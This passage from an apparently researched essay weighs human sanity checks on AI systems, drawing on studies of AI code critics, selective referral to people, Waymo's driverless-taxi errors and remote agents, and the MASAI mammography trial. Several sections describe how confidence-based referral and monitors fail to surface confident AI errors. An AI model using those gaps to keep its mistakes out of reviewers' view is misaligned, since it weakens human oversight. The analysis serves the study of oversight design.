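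On a large company's private code, the critics' performance was up to 25.5 per cent lower. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that nobody could recognise without knowing more about the project. Some critics also relied on misleading code comments or descriptions of the change.

The test does not penalise false alarms, and other results suggest that these remain a problem. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) evaluated five models with a score that combines the share of problems found with the share of reports that are correct. It reports a score of 0.066 out of 1 on real code changes and calls artificial tests "dangerously optimistic". Bugs in code are also often subtle, so finding them shows that machines can do part of a full review, but is weaker evidence that they can catch absurd mistakes that a model and its critic might share.

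### A person or a second machine

Only one of these studies directly compares adding a person with adding another machine. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used small photographs from ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Individual people labelled about 82 per cent of the photographs correctly, while thirteen image classifiers each labelled between 84.5 and 90 per cent correctly.

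The researchers paired each classifier with either a person or whichever other classifier helped most. They first calculated the best possible result, in which the pair is right whenever either member is. They then tried a simple method that uses the partner's answer only when the classifier's confidence is low. The table shows the results for a standard classifier and the most accurate one.

| | Standard classifier (%) | Most accurate classifier (%) |
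|---|---|---|
| Alone | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Best possible with a second classifier | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Best possible with a person | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| Low-confidence cases to a second classifier | 87.3 | 91.1 |
| Low-confidence cases to a person | 90.1 | 92.7 |

Adding a person helped more than adding the best second classifier in all thirteen cases, even though the person was less accurate than any of the classifiers. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, even when Liu and colleagues retrained them on different people's labels or built them on different networks.

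This supports the sixth premise, but it is a single study of an easy task. The classifiers had also learned from labels that contained many human mistakes. With clean labels, the best classifiers get nearly all of these pictures right, so a person would have little to add.

### Sending only some cases to a person

The simple method in the image study is a form of selective referral, in which a person sees only the cases that a machine flags. In another form, called *learning to defer*, the model learns both how to answer a case and when to hand it to an expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018.

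*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that needs no extra training. For each case, the program produces a set of possible answers. The developer uses cases with known answers to make the sets just large enough to contain the right answer, say, 95 per cent of the time. If the set contains a single answer, the program accepts it. Otherwise, the case goes to a person.

This saves most of the reviewer's time and prevents wrong overrides in every case that isn't sent for review. But the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. In 1,000 cases, about 50 sets may lack the right answer, and all 50 could be sets that contain only one answer, which nobody reviews. The guarantee also fails if new cases differ from those the developer used.

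All such designs can miss an absurd error when the model is confident in it. The models that miscounted the legs of five-legged animals rated their confidence at about 91 per cent. In the image study, a person could have raised the standard classifier's accuracy by as much as 10.9 percentage points, but referral by confidence raised it by only 5.1. Part of the shortfall came from confident errors that the person never saw, and part from correct answers that the person replaced with wrong ones.

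A second model may not be able to replace the human check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a cheap automatic judge was confident and wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three larger language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels, since four machines that all disagree with a label are sometimes right.

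Another option is to refer a case to a person when the input looks unlike the training data. Some methods measure how far the network's internal description of the input is from those of the training examples, and others rely on low confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither is reliable, because training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that its task doesn't need. A network that only separates cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. A distance method rated a random dog as stranger than a random familiar picture only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Confidence-based methods also flag familiar pictures that are merely ambiguous.

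A better detector of unusual inputs would catch an X-ray of a hand sent to a program built for chest X-rays. It would probably not help with altered riddles or the car wash question, because those inputs look ordinary.

An operator can have a person read a random sample of the unflagged outputs to look for confident errors, but a small sample will usually miss them. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs with 20 gross errors, and the machine checks flag 500 outputs that include 12 of the errors. The other eight are among the 9,500 unflagged outputs. A random sample of 500 of these would miss all eight about two times in three. To have a good chance of finding most of them, a person would have to read most of the unflagged outputs, which is nearly as much work as checking every output.

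## Two systems in use: driverless taxis and mammogram reading

The case for a human sanity check is very different for a driverless taxi than for a program that reads mammograms (X-ray images used in breast screening). A taxi often has to act within a second, but a radiologist can study a mammogram before anyone acts on the program's score.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. Crashes with any injury were 82 per cent rarer, and those that injured pedestrians 93 per cent rarer.

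Waymo produced this comparison itself, but its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The taxi crash data come from reports Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police records, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

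The human rates cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison does not show that the taxis are safer than a sober person who is paying attention. The rates also exclude freeways and do not account for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. With only three serious crashes, the exact percentage is uncertain, but chance could not plausibly explain such a large gap. The taxis' advantage varies by type of crash. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected.

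The comparison's main limitation for the argument about sanity checks is that it counts only crashes. If a taxi drives past a school bus while children are getting off and hits nobody, the error does not affect Waymo's figures.

### Gates, chains and school buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo vehicles and gates, chains and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. Nobody was hurt. The recall consisted of a software update, which Waymo had already installed on all 1,212 affected vehicles when it announced the recall. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions. A competent driver would rarely run into a closed gate, though a chain across a road may be harder to see. The report gives no human collision rate for comparison.

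The school bus errors are stranger. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A taxi approached from a side street and stopped beside a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The taxi then steered around the front of the bus and drove off along its other side, passing near children getting off. In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 violations. In one, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

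Waymo traced the problem to a feature that keeps its taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was in the school bus's way, and moved the taxi on. As with the car wash question, a normally sensible consideration, here keeping out of the bus's way, outweighed a requirement, here staying stopped.

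This is a gross error, but less clearly a non-humanlike one. People also pass school buses illegally, and when a Waymo taxi did so in Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Some of those drivers may have been impatient or not looking. It is harder to imagine a competent driver stopping for a bus, seeing the children and then driving around the front of it.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the school bus safety violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

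Other errors came to light in the meantime. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns taxis that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns taxis that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's taxis from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

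This history somewhat supports the premise that gross errors persist as systems improve, and one of the errors arose from an update. But the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026, so a longer list of incidents does not mean the taxis make more errors per mile.

### What remote staff can do

Waymo employs people to help its taxis remotely, but they do not watch the taxis drive. In February 2026, it had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). When a taxi's software sends a question, an agent answers it and then moves on to the next request, usually from a different taxi.

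Waymo said in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published that its agents may check whether a taxi is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject their advice. Agents cannot steer or brake, except with a tool that moves a stopped taxi at 2 miles per hour onto the shoulder of a fast road, which nobody had yet used outside training.

Agents take seconds, on average, to answer. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 47 metres in three seconds, so agents cannot prevent a sudden collision, and Waymo does not expect them to. As with other forms of selective referral, if the software does not register a situation as ambiguous, no person sees the error in time.

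Agents can also introduce errors. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the January incident in Austin. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

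The agent's answer in effect overrode the taxi's correct decision to stop. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain why the agent gave that answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The report also objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, but that cannot explain an error made in Michigan.

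A referral system with enough staff for an ordinary day can fail when one event makes many cases difficult at once, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests piled up and waiting taxis added to the congestion. Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area. Even if all 70 agents had been free to help, each would have had about a dozen taxis to look after.

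Outsiders cannot tell whether the agents prevent more errors than they cause. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, but this does not show how often agents answer the rest correctly.

### Finding errors after the drive

Nobody can check each decision in time, so most human review happens afterwards. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus error of this type on 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the whole fleet had the new software eight weeks after the first error. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the taxis would have driven about 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

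People outside Waymo helped identify the error. A media report prompted NHTSA's investigation, and the bus in the January incident had cameras that recorded passing cars. Observers could recognise the error without driving better than Waymo's software, because they only had to know that traffic must stop for a school bus. A sanity check relies on clear grounds for rejection like this one.

Unlike correcting individual decisions, reviewing a fleet in this way allows one repair to change every vehicle. But it cannot undo the first error, and it works best for errors that recur and leave a record. The school bus cases also show why a fixed rule may not be enough to replace a person. A rule never to pass an extended stop arm is easy to write, but the software still has to recognise the arm, and in January it referred that question to a person.

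### The MASAI trial

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in The Lancet in 2026, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

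The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI score therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but at least one always did.

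The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Sensitivity is the share of all these women's cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
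| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the sensitivity and specificity from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. The first row follows from the others. If screening finds *D* cancers and misses *I*, its sensitivity is *D*/(*D* + *I*), so

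*D* = *I* × sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity).

This agrees with Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which reports a 29 per cent increase in detected cancers. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, from two readings per woman to the equivalent of about 1.1.

Interval cancers fell by 12 per cent, which news reports emphasised, but this was a difference of about 11 women and could easily be due to chance. The trial provides firmer evidence that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, which is valuable given how much work it saved.

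AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some women from more serious disease, but other women might never have had symptoms. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large and aggressive tumours, which is more encouraging than the small drop in their total number.

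MASAI did not test a sanity check, because the radiologists read every mammogram rather than looking only for absurd scores. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can usually replace two without it. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial did not measure how much the radiologist adds to the AI.

### Whether radiologists and AI miss the same cancers

The AI seems to have helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed. Detection rose by 29 per cent while specificity stayed the same, which could hardly have happened if the AI had drawn attention only to cancers that two radiologists would have found anyway.

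The value of a human check depends on how often the reverse happens, with the AI giving a low score to a cancer that a radiologist can see. Comparing the two groups' totals cannot show this, because the groups consist of different women. Cancers that radiologists found in women with low scores would be better evidence, although a score of 9 does not mean the AI judged the woman healthy.

Researchers could measure the overlap directly by having the AI and radiologists judge the same mammograms independently, then following the women for at least two years to find the cancers that both had missed. Another radiologist, who did not know which reader had missed which cancer, would grade how visible each cancer had been. The Danish chest X-ray study used this kind of blind grading, but its results may not apply to mammograms.

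Even if radiologists can see the cancers that the AI misses, they may overlook them in practice. If the AI's scores are at all informative, cancers are rarer among the mammograms that only one radiologist reads than in the full set, so the prevalence effect should be stronger there. Knowing that the AI gave a mammogram a low score could make this worse, since wrong AI ratings have misled even very experienced radiologists in experiments.

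### Time, cost and the choice of reviewer

Waiting is a fairly safe option for a taxi beside a school bus. An unnecessary wait delays people by a minute or two, but moving off at the wrong time could kill a child. An agent should therefore tell the taxi to go only when almost certain that the bus is not loading. Waiting can also cause harm, as the San Francisco power cut showed, but a blocked street is usually much less serious than an injured child.

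Screening has no such default. A false alarm means further tests and worry for a healthy woman, and a missed cancer may grow for two years. The reviewer also needs more expertise. Almost any driver can recognise a stop arm, but only someone trained to read mammograms can tell that a low score is absurd, and they have to look at the image to do so. A sanity check would therefore save less time over a full review than it does for a chatbot's advice.

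European law will require human oversight of many such systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The article does not require them to be more accurate than the system or to redo its work.

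An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A mammogram program would normally fall under the later date. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 14 would not directly settle whether agents who see only what a taxi's software sends them provide effective oversight.
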